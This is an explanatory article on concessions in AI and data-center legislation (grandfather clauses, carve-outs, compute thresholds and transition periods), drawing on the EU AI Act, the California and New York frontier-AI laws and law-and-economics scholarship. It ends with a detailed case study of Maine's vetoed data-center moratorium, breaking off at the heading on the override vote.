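# Grandfather clauses and carve-outs in AI and compute legislation

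## What grandfather clauses, carve-outs and transition periods are

In April 2026, Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a bill to pause permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. She told the Legislature she would have signed it if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data center in Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026).

The exemption she wanted is an example of a concession, meaning a change that narrows, delays or weakens a bill in order to gain support for it. Legislators who regulate artificial intelligence (AI), data centers or computer chips have made many such changes since 2022, some to win votes and some to get a bill signed. Raising a threshold to win a governor's support is a concession, but making the same edit after learning that the threshold catches harmless models is a correction. Because the statute's text is the same in both cases,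 telling them apart usually takes letters, memos and vote counts.

### Five kinds of concession

A grandfather clause keeps things that existed before a cut-off date under the old rules, either temporarily or permanently. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one for high-risk systems, which include certain biometric systems. Under wording introduced by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply is exempt from them unless its provider significantly changes the design. The exemption covers the design, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date can keep selling units of the same type and model. The regulation's preamble calls this a "grace period", although it has no end date for a private company's unchanged system.

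The term "grandfather clause" comes from voting laws that Southern US states passed in the late nineteenth century, after Reconstruction, the period of federal supervision that followed the Civil War. These states imposed literacy tests and poll taxes to keep Black citizens from voting, but exempted men whose grandfathers had held the vote, which spared white voters and almost no Black ones. The US Supreme Court ruled against such clauses in 1915, but the term is still used for any rule that lets existing holders keep an old entitlement.

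A carve-out is an exemption for a named project, a type of actor or a type of activity, regardless of date. The Jay exemption would have been a carve-out because it depended on which project was involved. An exemption for every data center with a permit by a certain day would have been a grandfather clause. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most capable models, has a carve-out for cases where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government entity. Drafters can also exempt an activity through a definition, without calling it an exemption. The 2026 EU regulation defines "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk, so that software meant only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not count as serving a safety function.

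A threshold is a quantity below which a rule does not apply, such as megawatts, revenue, training cost or the computing power used to train a model. It becomes a concession when legislators raise it, or replace it with one that fewer companies meet, to gain support. New York made the second kind of concession in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act identifies the "large frontier developers" that have extra duties by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power, which the earlier text used, so fewer developers qualify.

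A transition period is the time between a duty becoming law and the duty applying to, or being enforced against, a given party. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2, 2026 to comply. Article 111 gives longer to providers of general-purpose models that reached the market before August 2, 2025, who have until August 2, 2027. A transition period can also cover everyone at once. The 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for another. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late.

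Finally, legislators can keep the same parties under a law but require less of them or fine them less. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of the RAISE Act set fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the negotiated version set them at $1 million and $3 million. Softer wording has a similar effect. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. Since 2026 it has required them to take measures that support this understanding, and it states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

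### Training compute, and what 10^25 and 10^26 mean

Several thresholds in AI law are based on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, not the number it performs per second. Lawmakers write this total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

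Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers when they wrote, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 1,000 running for a year, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips do not run at their rated speed throughout.

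Lawmakers want to regulate capability because of the risk of serious harm. They count operations instead because capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts data it has not seen, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. High compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small firms without naming them.

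*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a still less direct one, and concludes that compute should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler hold a similar view. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine, and capability tests to decide what precautions follow. They largely reject Hooker's 2024 argument that fixed compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. In their view, more efficient algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, and regulators can adjust the threshold as this happens, but this depends on regulators actually doing so.

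Drafters also have to decide which operations to count. Developers usually train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because refinement typically added about 1 percent to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. They acknowledge that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in compute would. California also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. The choice matters more as developers shift computing power from pre-training to later stages.

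Two thresholds for training compute recur in the laws, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10^26. California and New York now classify a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as a "frontier model", a term otherwise used loosely for the most capable models of the day.

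Around mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations. It estimated about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 3.4 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch labelled speculative, had numerical estimates above 10^26. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch estimates compute from test scores instead. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch could not confidently place another 22 models above or below 10^25. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell which developers a compute threshold covers.

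That list is now more than a year old. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, was about 5 × 10^26. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. Setting the threshold at 10^26 instead of 10^25 therefore delays coverage of the leading developers by about a year and a half, and of slower ones by longer, provided that legislators don't change the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

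### Where a bill can fail with a majority behind it

A bill can have majority support and still not become law. In Congress and in most US states, a bill goes first to a committee, whose chair may never schedule a vote on it, and then to the full chamber. The second chamber repeats these steps and must pass an identical text. In the US Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president or governor can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber in Congress, Maine, New York and California. Committees handle many bills, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summaries* covers 380 measures from a single session and gives the last stage reached by each one that did not become law.

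At every one of these stages, one person or a minority can stop a bill that most members favor. Sponsors therefore aim concessions at whoever holds that power, since pleasing members who would have voted yes anyway doesn't help the bill pass. The concessions available also depend on the stage. A committee chair can ask for amendments while the text is still open, but a governor must accept or reject a finished bill, or bargain over a later one. An override is a poor fallback for a sponsor who refused to concede, because it requires a far larger majority than the one that passed the bill. The Maine Legislature sustained Mills's veto the following week, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

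By custom, a New York governor can bargain over a bill the legislature has already passed by signing it on condition that lawmakers later change it through a second law, called a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on this condition, with the changes to follow the next year, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the act in June 2025, Hochul signed it on December 19, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

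In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both adopt the same text, and no executive can veto it. The Council usually decides by a weighted majority, so four or more governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law that most governments want.

A saving amendment is one that makes a bill pass when it would otherwise fail. Few concessions can be shown to meet that test, because the alternative version of the bill was never put to a vote. A written statement from the person who held the veto, such as Mills's letter, is about the best evidence available.

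### How long a concession lasts, and what it changes

Some concessions expire automatically. After December 2, 2026, older generators of synthetic content must mark their output just as new ones must, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities lose their protection under the AI Act's grandfather clause on August 2, 2030. A lower fine or a carve-out without an end date stays in force until legislators vote to remove it, and the parties that benefit have a strong incentive to oppose its removal.

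A temporary concession can also produce a permanent one. The AI Act's grandfather clause originally had a fixed cut-off date of August 2, 2026. The 2026 regulation tied that date to the start of the high-risk duties and postponed those duties by sixteen months for one group of systems and twelve for the other. A private company that first sells a high-risk system in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet duties that the old wording would have imposed, as long as the design stays the same. The effect depends on how often providers redesign their products and what regulators accept as a "significant" change. AI companies revise their software often, so many of these exemptions may end early.

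Thresholds are harder to classify because they have no expiry date, yet growing compute pushes more models over a fixed line each year. The California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. It instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, though the department can only recommend a new threshold.

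Concessions also differ in whether they change who is covered or what the covered parties must do. Grandfather clauses, carve-outs and higher thresholds reduce coverage, which is the share of the targeted models, companies, facilities or risk that a law reaches. Softer duties and smaller fines leave coverage unchanged but weaken the law's effect on those it covers. Transition periods mainly delay duties, although a model that its developer retires before the period ends never becomes subject to them.

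California's law mixes the two. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The clause that sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would owe nothing under that clause, even though the law covers it.

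## Why legislators grant them

A legislator who exempts a company or delays a duty gives up some of the bill's protection, commonly for one of three reasons. Changing the rules may be unfair to people who relied on the old ones, or bringing existing facilities up to a new standard may cost more than the improvement is worth. Either can be a reason to think that the exemption or delay makes a better law. The third reason is that the bill may lack the votes to pass without the change, in which case legislators may accept a worse law to get it passed.

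### Fairness to those who relied on the old law

A company that builds a data center commits money for many years under the rules in force at the time. The US Supreme Court stated the general argument for protecting such commitments in a 1994 case, writing that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted." Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, cites that passage as an example of a common view but considers it incomplete, because anyone who appeals to people's expectation that the law will stay the same has to explain why people expect that.

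Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls the argument from investors' expectations circular. Investors can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments normally grant one, so their expectations cannot settle whether governments should. Kaplow also points out that a law that applies only to the future can still change what past investments earn. In his example, an investment pays off evenly over thirty years and a tax rule changes after the first year, so the change affects twenty-nine years of income.

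Legal changes also produce windfalls, and Kaplow observes that people who want relief for the losers say little about taxing the winners. If a state pauses new data centers, the owners of existing ones gain from the lack of new competitors. If legislators protected expectations consistently, they would take away that gain as well as relieve losses.

A more practical version of the argument is that companies will invest less if they fear stricter rules later. Shavell agrees, but doubts that this is a loss to society. A company that meets a safety standard usually doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it already has reason to do more of the harmful activity than it should. His answer assumes that the new standard is sensible.

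The fairness argument is strongest where compliance is impossible. A developer cannot go back and keep records of a training run that ended last year, which justifies excusing the missing records but not a failure to report next year's accidents. Kaplow would not always grant even this narrow excuse. Where a product was dangerous all along, he sees a case for making its producer pay for past harm, because producers who expected such a rule would have made less of the product and looked harder for the danger.

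### When an exemption saves more than it costs

Shavell bases his case for grandfathering on cost. Suppose a safety rule costs 4 to meet in a new facility, where the builder can plan for it, and 10 in an existing one, where the owner has to halt work and rebuild. The table shows the net result for society at two levels of avoided harm.

| Harm avoided per facility | New facility (cost 4) | Existing facility (cost 10) | Who should have to comply |
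|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | gain of 2 | loss of 4 | new facilities only |
| 12 | gain of 8 | gain of 2 | both |

When the harm is 6, the best rule includes the exemption for existing facilities, and a legislator would want it even with no votes to gain. The exemption wastes 2 for every facility it covers when the harm is 12.

Sometimes legislators have to choose one rule for old and new facilities, for example because nobody can verify when each one started. With a harm of 6, binding everyone loses 4 for each old facility and gains 2 for each new one. If there are equal numbers of old and new facilities, it is better to leave the law unchanged. If there are three new facilities for every old one, binding everyone gains 6 for every 4 it loses. The case for leaving the law unchanged is therefore weaker in a fast-growing industry.

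Applying a new rule to existing facilities may also achieve less, because they already have some protection. Shavell gives the example of a company whose safety device holds the risk of an accident at 7 percent. If the harm from an accident turns out to be $700,000, keeping the device means an expected harm of $49,000. Replacing it with one that cuts the risk to 5 percent costs $20,000 and leaves an expected harm of $35,000, for a total of $55,000, so the company should keep the old device. If the harm turns out to be $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4 percent, the company should replace the old one, because replacing it totals $58,000 and keeping it totals $63,000.

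If removing the old device costs another $8,000, the second result reverses and the exemption makes sense again. But a company that is already rebuilding its plant might spend only $1,000 on removal, and it should then replace the device. For this reason, a well-designed grandfather clause ends when the owner makes a major change, as the EU's clause for high-risk AI systems does. However, owners may put off useful improvements to keep the exemption.

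Shavell's argument covers only lasting precautions that are expensive to change, such as a cooling system or a building's distance from the road. He sees no reason to grandfather behavior that a company can adjust at any time, such as how often it conducts inspections. Most duties in the California and New York AI laws, such as publishing reports and notifying the state of incidents, seem closer to inspections. Shavell counts staff training and reporting procedures as lasting investments, but a company would lose something when the rule changed only if it had already set them up to satisfy an earlier rule.

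Many AI laws replaced no earlier rule. Shavell says that in that situation, applying the new rule to an old facility with no precautions does as much good as applying it to a new one, so only the extra cost of retrofitting can justify an exemption. Legislators seldom know that cost, while the companies know it and have an interest in overstating it.

The case for an exemption can also weaken over time, as old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and new equipment improves. Shavell criticizes the open-ended exemption of old US power plants partly for this reason. He objects less to exempting a house that stands 30 feet from a road where a new rule requires 50, because moving the house will never be cheap and the benefit is mostly aesthetic.

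### Expecting relief changes what companies do

These calculations take the existing facilities as given. Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that uncertainty about future law is in many respects like other uncertainty that businesses face. In a later article, he compares it to flood risk. If the government always compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because someone else pays part of the loss. Likewise, companies that expect an exemption from any future safety rule will invest too much in products that may turn out to be dangerous.

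The cost of 10 for an existing facility may be that high because its builder expected an exemption. A builder who expected to have to comply might spend 1 on leaving space for the equipment, which would cut the later cost from 10 to 4. Applying the rule to that facility would then be worthwhile even at a harm of 6. A builder who expects an exemption has no reason to spend the 1.

An announced cut-off date also gives companies a reason to hurry. In the example, a company that starts building just before the date avoids a cost of 4, so it would pay up to 4 to start early. Each company that does so saves 4 but leaves a harm of 6 in place, so society loses 2, plus the cost of rushing. Shavell accepts this point and concludes that the best amount of grandfathering is lower than his basic model implies. Legislators can limit the rush by choosing a cut-off date that falls before the bill became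 public.

He rejects the rest of the objection for most laws. When a regulator tells companies which equipment to install, they can't prepare too little, because the choice isn't theirs. The regulator can also allow for possible future changes when it sets the first standard, and grant exemptions only where a change would be wasteful. On this view, Kaplow's criticism applies to taxes and strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes and decides whether new equipment is worth buying.

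The reply is weakest where no standard existed before. Developers of the largest AI models mostly chose their own precautions before 2025, so the prospect of an exemption could affect what they chose. The reply also assumes that legislators grant exemptions only when the costs justify them, which is doubtful for exemptions that come out of a negotiation. Kaplow makes a similar assumption in the other direction, since most of his analysis supposes that the new law is good, though he says that relief from a bad law can be beneficial.

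Kaplow and Shavell also differ over insurance. Kaplow argues that companies worried about legal change can buy insurance or spread their ownership among many investors. Shavell agreed in 2008 that private insurance made government relief from this risk unnecessary, but his *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) concludes that such insurance is largely unavailable, because a new law causes losses to many policyholders at once. He therefore favored new standards somewhat weaker than the usual comparison of costs and benefits would recommend. This helps small firms more than large ones because, as Kaplow notes, a corporation with thousands of shareholders has already spread its risk.

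### Reforms that fail although most people would gain

A law can be fair and beneficial overall and still lack support. The usual explanation is that a few losers with a lot at stake organize against it, while the many winners each gain too little to bother. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) describes another obstacle, which is that some of the winners may not know they will win.

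In their example, scaled here to 100 voters, 60 people each gain 0.2 from a reform and the other 40 each lose 0.2. Forty of the winners know they will gain, because they already work in the industry that benefits. The other 20 winners and the 40 losers can't tell which group they are in. Each of these 60 people has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an average loss of 0.067. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, although it would have passed by the same margin if everyone had known the outcome.

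Rejecting a good reform tends to be a lasting mistake because voters never learn that it would have helped them, whereas they can repeal a reform once they see that it has hurt most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business groups opposed the change beforehand and defended it afterwards.

A concession can break this deadlock. In the example, cutting each loser's loss from 0.2 to less than 0.1, perhaps through a transition period, makes the average outcome positive for all 60 undecided voters. Promising to compensate the losers later works less well, because the majority that has gained by then has a reason to break the promise. An exemption in the bill is safer for its beneficiaries because it takes effect with the duty, though a later legislature can still repeal it.

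*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the article of the same title, gives more reason to expect reforms to last once they pass, because people move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. The same process can entrench an exemption, because companies that build their plans around it will fight to preserve it.

AI laws face both obstacles. The companies that must comply with a safety rule know who they are, but the people it would spare from an accident don't, and most will never find out.

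### Counting votes

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100 and has 46. Its sponsor adds an exemption for existing data centers, which wins over 7 members who worried about local jobs. But 3 of the original supporters decide the bill is no longer worth having and withdraw their support. The count is now 46 + 7 − 3 = 50, so the weakened bill still fails. The exemption would have worked only if no more than 2 supporters had withdrawn.

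*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) models lobbyists who can offer each legislator a different payment. They pay the most to legislators who are slightly opposed, rather than to strong supporters or strong opponents. A sponsor who needs 5 more votes has the same reason to focus on the opponents closest to supporting the bill. But an exemption differs from a private payment because every member votes on the same text, including those who dislike the exemption. A carve-out for one named project comes closest to a private payment, because it gives one member something valuable in their district and changes little elsewhere.

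A sponsor with 51 votes may still want more, because a coalition larger than a bare majority can be cheaper to hold together. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) found this in a model where two sides take turns buying votes and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition.

In a simple example, nine legislators are indifferent to a bill, five votes pass it, and an opponent is willing to spend just under 10 to stop it. If the sponsor wins over exactly five members, the opponent needs to turn only one of them, so the sponsor must give each of the five a benefit worth 10, for a total of 50. If the sponsor wins over all nine, the opponent has to turn five, so a benefit of 2 each is enough to deter the opponent, for a total of 18. In practice, the later votes come from members who dislike the bill more, so adding votes eventually raises the sponsor's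 total.

*Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) corrects an error in one of Groseclose and Snyder's propositions, for which Banks had found a counterexample, by adding the assumption that the winning side does not pay every member of its coalition. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on that proposition. A bill's comfortable final margin therefore doesn't prove that its concessions were unnecessary, since the margin may have discouraged a late attack.

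### Saving amendments and votes that mislead

A saving amendment changes how members on both sides should vote. Suppose 46 members support a strict bill but would also accept a version with an exemption. Another 7 will vote for the bill only with the exemption. The remaining 47 want no law, but they prefer the version with the exemption to the strict one. The chamber votes on the exemption first and then on the bill.

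If all members vote for the version they prefer, the 47 opponents and the 7 moderates adopt the exemption by 54 to 46. The weakened bill then passes by 53 to 47, and the opponents have helped enact a law they didn't want. They do better by voting against the exemption, even though they prefer the weakened bill to the strict one, because the strict bill gets only 46 votes and fails.

The supporters can foresee this, so they should vote for the exemption even though they would prefer the bill without it. With the 7 moderates, they have 53 votes, enough to adopt the exemption and then pass the bill. The members who dislike the exemption therefore vote for it, while most of those who like it vote against it. Political scientists call it sophisticated voting when members vote based on where a choice will lead rather than which option they prefer at that moment.

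Opponents can also use the opposite tactic, a "killer amendment", which drives away more supporters than it attracts. They add it to the bill and then vote against the amended version. An exemption could work this way if it were so broad that the bill's strongest supporters abandoned the bill.

Members do not always vote strategically, because they have to predict the final count correctly and explain their votes to voters at home. A member from a district with a planned data center may find it hard to defend a vote against exempting it, whatever the strategy. In Maine, a vote against exempting the Jay project could come from someone who wanted a strict pause or from someone who wanted no pause.

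### Telling the reasons apart in the record

The wording of an exemption can suggest why legislators granted it. If they wanted to protect people who had relied on the existing law, the exemption should cover everyone who had committed money by the cut-off date, and that date should be no later than the day the bill became public. If they wanted to avoid wasteful rebuilding, the legislative record should contain estimates of rebuilding costs, and the exemption should end when the owner makes major changes anyway. An exemption for one named project fits either motive only if no other project is in the same position.

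Looking at who benefits from an exemption can also help show why legislators granted it. The EU's 2026 postponement of its high-risk duties applied to future entrants as well as companies already in the market, so protecting those that had relied on the old law cannot be the only reason for it. The official reason was that standards and authorities were not ready in time, which is a concern about the cost and feasibility of complying.

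Sponsors rarely say in public that they weakened a bill to win votes, and usually defend the change as fair or practical. Better evidence is a sequence in which a vote count falls short, the bill is amended, and named members then change sides. A letter or a signing condition can be clearer still, but it explains only the sponsor's reason for conceding. Governor Hochul's condition for signing the RAISE Act shows why the legislature agreed to changes, but not whether she wanted them because she thought the original duties were too costly, because companies had lobbied her, or both.

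Kaplow notes that a ban that applies only to newcomers can leave existing producers better off than no ban at all would, because it protects them from competition. Shavell acknowledges that this kind of self-interest probably accounts for a significant part of existing grandfathering. A company that opposed a bill until it received an exemption, and then supported the same duties for its competitors, probably wanted more than relief from the cost of rebuilding.

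## Maine and New York: exemptions from a pause on data centers

Maine legislators' refusal of a concession is unusually well documented. Governor Mills publicly stated her condition before the final vote, the House held roll-call votes on an exemption and on the bill on the same day, and Mills gave her reasons in her veto message. New York's legislature passed a similar pause two months later that included some exemptions. Governor Hochul then ordered a separate pause with different exemptions.

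### What the Maine bill covered

The Maine bill, LD 307, was a placeholder with no working text until March 2026, when the legislature's energy committee split over what to put in it. The final bill was based on one version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. The amendment would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits before November 1, 2027, for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more. A new council would have studied the effects of data centers on electricity rates, the grid and the environment and reported by February 1, 2027.

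The text had no exemptions and no cut-off date, so a developer with half its permits would have had to stop, just like one that had not applied for any. Members argued about planned projects and hardly discussed existing data centers because, according to the Maine House Democrats, Maine had no large AI data centers at the time.

The pause would have lasted about 15 months, rather than the 18 described in news reports, because ordinary laws from the session did not take effect until July 29, 2026 (Maine County Commissioners Association, *Maine Legislative Update*, 2026). Agencies could have kept issuing permits until then, so a developer close to finishing its applications might have avoided the pause by hurrying.

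### The project in Jay

The developers in Jay planned to turn the Androscoggin paper mill, which closed in 2023, into a data center. JGT2 Redevelopment, which owns the site, intends to hand the building over to Sentinel Data Centers, a New York company, as The Maine Monitor reported in *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

Reports disagree about the project's size and cost. Tony McDonald, a principal in JGT2, told the Sun Journal that it was an 82-megawatt proposal and very different from the "hyperscale" centers behind AI. In *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Governor's Veto*, Egan (2026) expects it to use about 100 megawatts and puts its cost at about $1.5 billion, far above the governor's figure of $550 million.

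The bill covered the project whichever size is correct, since both figures are at least four times the threshold. McDonald's distinction between AI and other computing would not have exempted it either, because the bill defined a data center by its equipment for processing, storing and transmitting data, whatever the data was for. Legislators could have exempted the Jay project by raising the threshold to about 100 megawatts, but that would also have exempted every smaller project.

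The Jay project was probably the most advanced one above the threshold. Egan, who writes for a firm that tracks industrial construction, counted it as Maine's only active data center project. News From The States' *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* reports that members also debated a proposed center in Sanford. With an exemption limited to Jay, the pause would still have covered the Sanford center, if it reached 20 megawatts, and any later projects of that size.

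### How an exemption would have worked

The energy committee also produced a version of the bill with an exemption procedure, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. It kept the 20-megawatt threshold and the end date, but let a developer ask the Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, for an exemption order. The developer had to meet two conditions before the law took effect:

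- It controlled the site, through ownership, a purchase agreement or a binding long-term lease or option.
- It had a binding agreement to connect to the grid, or the utility's written confirmation that capacity was available without upgrades paid for through customers' rates.

It also had to show that it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit the money, and that it would pay for any grid upgrades the center needed. The commission then had to find that the center would not materially raise grid costs for Maine customers, harm local water supplies or raise costs for other gas users. Even if a project passed every test, the commission could refuse the order or attach conditions to it.

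This exemption combines a grandfather clause with a test of harm. The first two conditions protect developers who had already made commitments, and the required findings on rates and water screen out projects that would cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent. But the cut-off date was generous. If this version had become an ordinary law, developers would have had until July 29, more than three months after the legislature's final vote, to obtain an option on a site and a letter from the utility. Following Shavell's advice to choose a date before the bill becomes public would have prevented this.

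The House voted on a third text, an amendment to the version without exemptions. LegiScan's record of the bill, *ME LD307* (2026), shows that the bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, moved the amendment. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* appears to describe the same proposal. It says that the Public Utilities Commission would have applied additional review criteria to projects seeking exemptions, through formal proceedings or with hired consultants. If it does describe the same amendment, members were voting on a review that Jay would still have had to pass, rather than on a guaranteed exemption for that project by name.

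### Who voted the exemption down

The House rejected the exemption by 115 votes to 29 on April 6 (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 735*, 2026). Sachs voted against the amendment she had moved. The House then advanced the bill without it by 82 to 62 (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 736*, 2026). The same 144 members took part in both votes, so they can be sorted into four groups by how they voted on each.

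| | Voted for the pause | Voted against the pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the exemption | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Voted against the exemption | 63 | 52 | 115 |
| Total | 82 | 62 | 144 |

The lists show that 63 of the 115 who voted against the exemption, or 55 percent, went on to vote for the pause, so most of the exemption's opponents were not trying to defeat the bill. The exemption would have lost by 29 to 63 even without the other 52 votes against it, and it would have passed by 92 to 52 if all 63 had supported it.

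The 52 members who opposed both the exemption and the pause may have voted strategically against the exemption because adding it could have led the governor to sign the bill. Representative Steven Foster, who voted against both, praised the governor on April 29 for trying to let the Jay project move forward, according to Kail in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*. His votes fit that strategy, but he may simply have opposed the bill in any form. Members could also have disliked the exemption's terms, which would have required a developer to go through a state proceeding to use it.

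It is unclear whether the 10 members who supported the exemption but not the pause would have accepted a compromise. They voted on the pause after the exemption had failed, so they never had to decide on a pause that included it.

If 9 of the 82 House members who voted for the pause had switched sides, it would still have passed by 73 to 71. In the Senate, where the bill's final passage was by 21 to 13 according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026), 3 supporters could have switched without defeating it. Adding the exemption would have defeated the bill only if more supporters than that had switched in either chamber and no opponents had switched to replace them. The recorded votes don't show how many members would have switched.

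### A week in which the text was still open

After the April 6 vote, the House and Senate approved the bill on April 8, but the legislature still had to settle its cost, a one-time $95,000 for the study council. LegiScan's history shows that both chambers reopened the text on April 13 and adopted another amendment, proposed by Representative Gattine, so they could have added an exemption then.

They also knew that Governor Mills wanted an exemption for Jay. CAI's *Maine Legislature passes first in the nation ban on data centers* (2026), published that day, reports that she had said the bill needed one to get her support. Egan reports that she had sought it while legislators were still developing the bill. The next day, the House passed the final version by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, without the exemption.

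Supporters may have doubted that she would carry out the threat, or they may have preferred no law to one with an exemption; their votes don't show which. They knew they lacked the numbers to override her, since both margins were well short of two thirds.

### The governor's reasons and the sponsor's reply

Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. In her message, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine, she called a pause appropriate, given the effects of large data centers on electricity rates and the environment in other states. She objected only that the bill did not exempt the project at the mill in Jay. She wrote that the town had spent two years on the project after earlier attempts to reuse the mill failed, and that the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. It was under contract and had several permits.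 The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and she expected this to prevent the harms the bill was meant to address.

The Maine State Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill and cited Jay. Unlike Mills, who supported a pause, the Chamber's president objected to any blanket moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. An exemption for Jay would have satisfied Mills, but probably not the Chamber.

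Sachs disputed the facts behind the governor's case. In the debate on overriding the veto, she said that some of the permits belonged to an earlier project that was not a data center, and that agencies had not yet issued others (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). She added that town officials had learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill. That is hard to reconcile with the governor's account of two years' work, unless the work began with a different plan for the site. The energy committee had asked for proof that the center would use little water and energy, but had not received it. Sachs also said she had repeatedly asked, without success, to meet Mills or get details supporting the governor's assurances.

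Representative Ambureen Rana objected to exemptions in general. Kail reports that she argued exemptions for particular places or projects would not work because the effects could reach beyond a town's borders. A data center's demand for power can affect customers across the grid, whether or not the host town welcomes the center. Her objection has less force against the committee's exemption procedure, which would have required the commission to consider costs to customers throughout the state, though its water test covered only local and regional supplies.

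The procedure would also have partly addressed Sachs's complaint about missing evidence, because McDonald's company or Sentinel would have had to prove its claims to the commission or remain under the pause. The state would have paid for some of this work, as the committee's version set aside $201,608 for consultants, and the outcome would have depended on the commission's judgment. But Mills and Sachs disagreed mainly about whether the project would do harm, and a formal proceeding could have examined that question better than a floor debate.

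Members also disagreed about how the pause would have affected the project in Jay. McDonald told the town's board in March that the pause would end the project, but Representative Daniel Ankeles thought it might have survived in some form. JGT2 planned to deliver the building by the end of 2026 and Sentinel planned to develop the site during 2027, so the pause would have covered most of the construction period. If Sentinel still needed permits, it would have faced a delay of at least many months, and it could have invested in another state instead.

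### The override vote

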